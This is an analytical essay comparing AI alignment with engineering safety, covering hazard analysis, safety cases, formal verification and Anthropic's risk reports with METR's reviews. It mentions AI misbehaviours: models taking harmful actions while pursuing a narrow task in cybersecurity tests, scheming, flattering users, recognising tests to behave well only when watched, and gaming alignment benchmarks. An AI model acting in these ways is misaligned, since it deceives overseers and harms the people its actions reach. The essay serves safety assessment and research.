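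Khlaaf argues that treating the two as one has allowed developers to "abdicate safety by equating safety measures with a system meeting its intent". A company that checks whether users got the answers they wanted has tested a requirement, but it hasn't examined who could be hurt when the model gives those answers. She concludes that alignment is not enough for safety and should not count as a subset of it.

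This is close to Leveson's argument that software can be correct but unsafe, and it works well against a narrow idea of alignment, in which a model does whatever its user wants. But the boundary between safety and alignment is less sharp than Khlaaf suggests. She calls measures of alignment subjective, yet her own definition of safety covers "undesirable" effects as well as harmful ones, and somebody has to decide which effects are undesirable. The methods differ more clearly, because requirements writers specify what the system should do, while hazard analysts start with how somebody could get hurt and work backwards.

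Khlaaf also doubts that developers can borrow every method engineers use to control hazards. Rigorous software development, for example, helps less than usual because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

### An operational design domain for each use

She proposes defining an operational design domain for each intended use of a general-purpose model and assessing the risks within it. She points out that aviation authorities approve a particular design under specific requirements and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle that could do anything. The domain would cover the application, the people involved, the data and interfaces through which harm could arise, and the assets at stake. It would also cover characteristics such as age, language or disability that may expose some people to more harm than others.

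For the clinic, the domain might include the facts that doctors use the summaries when they prescribe, that the notes come from one record system, and that some notes are in a second language. One hazard is that a doctor prescribes a drug without knowing the patient is allergic to it. The clinic could demand a more accurate model. It could also have an ordinary program copy each patient's allergies from the database to the prescribing screen, which would make an omission from the summary much less dangerous without changing the model.

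This works for a clinic because the clinic controls how its staff use the model. It works less well for a public chatbot, whose users choose their own tasks. The company can block some uses, but a domain of "any lawful request" rules out very little. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run it outside the domains the developer has described. Khlaaf acknowledges that it is hard to set a tolerable risk for general-purpose models, because nobody can quantify their failures as engineers do for control equipment.

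### Is avoiding harm part of what people intend?

Many alignment researchers would reply that Khlaaf's target is too narrow. People who ask for help with a task usually do not want anyone hurt, so a model that hurts someone has failed to act on their intentions. Anthropic uses "alignment" in this broader sense. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents in the cybersecurity tests partly to poor operational security and partly to two alignment issues, one of which is a "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task".

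A general-purpose model that can interpret "don't hurt anyone" may apply it to a danger that nobody listed, which a pedestrian detector cannot do. This general tendency to avoid harm is useful because lists of hazards always have gaps. A rule against crossing solid white lines, for example, covers only the situations its writers thought of.

But a model can have this tendency and still cause harm because it is wrong about the facts. A well-meaning person would also write the email if they had good reason to believe that the request came from a bank's security staff. A model that sincerely mistakes a real network for a simulation could likewise be acting as a well-meaning person would. The second alignment issue Anthropic identified was motivated reasoning, so better alignment might have prevented some of the break-ins. Disconnecting the network would have prevented the four that depended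 on the misconfiguration, whatever the models' tendencies were.

Tests of alignment can also miss much of the harm. Suppose 1,000 fraudsters a month ask a model to write bank emails, and half of them word the request in a way that reveals the fraud. The model refuses 95 per cent of those requests and none of the others. It would score 95 per cent on a test made up of recognisable fraud, yet 525 of the 1,000 fraudsters would get their email.

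One could define an aligned model as one that never contributes to harm, whatever it knows. The reply that aligned models are safe would then be true by definition, but developers could establish alignment only by studying who gets hurt, which is the work Khlaaf wants them to do. She anticipated this reply and answered that risk assessment is necessary however good a system's intent is, because complex systems with well-intentioned specifications still cause harm that nobody explored. Alignment may lower the risk, but engineers still have to find out by how much and whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

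### Safety cases that start from hazards

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, have been adopting safety cases since about 2024. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises most of these for concentrating on release and arguing that the finished model shows no dangerous capabilities. It points out that in aerospace, an engine is safe to use because its designers made decisions throughout development that reduced the chance of harm, and tests before release are only one part of the safety argument.

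They want developers to start by identifying hazards, as the older industries do, and a named owner to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. The evidence would come from the model's whole life, including the choice of training data and what happens after release.

One of their examples is a model's ability to help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The knowledge comes partly from the training data, and developers can't remove all of it because the dataset is too large. Training on human ratings makes harmful answers rarer but doesn't stop them all, so developers also train the model to reason about its safety rules before it answers. The owner then has to decide what to do about the remaining risk and about side effects, such as the model flattering users because people rate flattery highly.

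The other example is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims but does not. In Leveson's terms this looks more like a cause than a hazard, and treating it as the hazard could lead developers to focus on the model and neglect what it is connected to. Feakins and colleagues also cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced scheming, the covert pursuit of other aims, from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. They suggest that a developer might accept the remainder as residual risk. However, these figures measure how often the behaviour occurs and, like the pedestrian model's detection rate, they cannot be used to estimate harm until somebody works out what a scheming model could do in a particular setting.

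Existential risk creates a further difficulty because the severity of human extinction seems infinite, and multiplying it by even a negligible probability would give an infinite risk. Feakins and colleagues would handle this with the British principle of reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable, which lets an owner stop when the cost of further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But if the harm counts as infinite, no cost could be disproportionate, so the principle helps only if people agree to give extinction a very large but finite weight.

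Habli and colleagues at York had already proposed a broader scheme in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), where BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. It covers both narrow and general-purpose AI, and it places the model's new hazards within a safety case for the whole system and the people around it. This follows from Habli's definition of AI safety, which concerns harm caused by the use of AI.

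Bloomfield and Rushby emphasize design more in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024). They consider it infeasible to understand a learned component as thoroughly as critical systems require, so they would trust it as little as possible and surround it with simpler guards. The program that copies allergies to the prescribing screen is one such guard. A guard that judges whether an email is fraudulent would need to understand language, so it would probably be another language model with some of the same weaknesses.

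### Proving that outputs are harmless

Dalrymple and colleagues take a different route in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They want a mathematical guarantee, which requires a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world, and the safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that people can check. Where certainty is impossible, the proof can limit the probability of harm:

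P(unacceptable effect, given the output and the world model) ≤ ε

Bak and Tran's analysis of ACAS Xu had the same parts on a small scale. The equations of flight were the world model, keeping aircraft 500 feet apart was the specification, and the backward search was the verifier. Clark Barrett, who helped write the guaranteed-safe proposal, also worked on Reluplex.

Under this proposal, the specification describes kinds of harm to rule out, so an output that meets it can't cause those kinds of harm if the world model is accurate. This answers much of Khlaaf's objection, but it makes the world model the most difficult part. Engineers can calculate, at least approximately, how a proposed schedule would affect a power grid. They would need to know who asked for an email, who will read it and whether that person will believe it to calculate its effects.

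Feakins and colleagues expect formal methods to struggle with neural networks that have general-purpose abilities. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will soon prove a language model harmless in every use. It is a weaker objection to checking each plan the model produces before anyone carries it out, because the verifier would not need to analyse the network. More capable AI may make such proofs easy to produce. But a proof can't show that the world model matches the world, so people would still have to check that by observation.

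The clinic shows how the two proposals differ in practice. Engineers could prove that no dose the model recommends exceeds a limit calculated from the patient's weight and kidney function. This proof would be much stronger evidence about overdoses than a set of test cases, but it would not cover a nurse who gives the right dose to the wrong patient unless the world model included nurses. A safety case could use the proof for overdoses and rely on barcodes, staff training and incident reports for mix-ups. The reader would have to weigh these different kinds of evidence, since they could not be reduced to one theorem.

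The safety case seems more practical for most current uses of language models, with proofs used where engineers understand the consequences well enough to write them down.

### A low risk without proof of good behaviour

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how much can be claimed about harm without evidence that a model behaves as intended. It argues that several claims together show the risk of catastrophe from misalignment is low. These include that the models are unlikely to have strong capabilities for acting in secret, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several other kinds of misalignment.

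METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

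The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

Their judgement is consistent with the engineering definition of safety, since a model whose aims nobody has verified poses little risk of catastrophe if it lacks the ability to cause one. A formula like the one for faults in aircraft software separates the two kinds of evidence:

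P(catastrophe) = P(harmful attempt) × P(success, given an attempt)

Alignment evidence concerns the chance of a harmful attempt, while evidence about capabilities and safeguards concerns the chance that an attempt succeeds. To use invented numbers, suppose assessors can say only that the chance of an attempt is below 1 in 10, but that an attempt would succeed at most 1 time in 10,000. The chance of catastrophe is then at most 1 in 100,000, so even weak evidence of alignment can support a claim of low risk.

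### When capabilities grow

If a later model could succeed 1 time in 10, the limit would rise a thousandfold to 1 in 100, even with the same evidence about its aims. To bring the limit back to 1 in 100,000, the developer would have to show that the chance of a harmful attempt was below 1 in 10,000, or add safeguards that stopped nearly all attempts.

The two probabilities may also be linked. A more capable model may be better at recognising tests, and could then behave well in them and badly elsewhere. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its assessment. Evidence of good behaviour could therefore become less reliable just as developers start to depend on that evidence.

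This change is already under way. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) put the risk from misaligned actions by the company's models at "very low, but not fully negligible". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's later report, notes that Anthropic had raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low".

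The evidence that models are incapable has also weakened, most visibly for another threat Anthropic assesses, a model automating research and development and so leading to a catastrophe. In May, METR (2026) agreed that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of how its staff used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because other evidence, including its own tests, showed that the model was incapable.

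By June, tests alone could no longer answer the question. METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, and could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks, a judgement that also drew on past trends and information from Anthropic.

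In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Two weeks later, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

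Once a developer can no longer argue that its model is incapable, it has to rely on safeguards and alignment. These were the parts of Anthropic's case that persuaded METR's reviewers least. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that a good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to game the benchmark. She adds that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify or refute.

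Developers who argue that a model is safe because it is incapable of causing harm could at least state when that argument no longer holds, much as the pedestrian model's supplier limited its promise to 50 kilometres per hour. They could name the tasks the model must fail for the argument to hold, and test every new version on them. If a version passed, or if the tests became too easy to show a limit, the developer would need another argument before using that version, even if the model had never harmed anyone.
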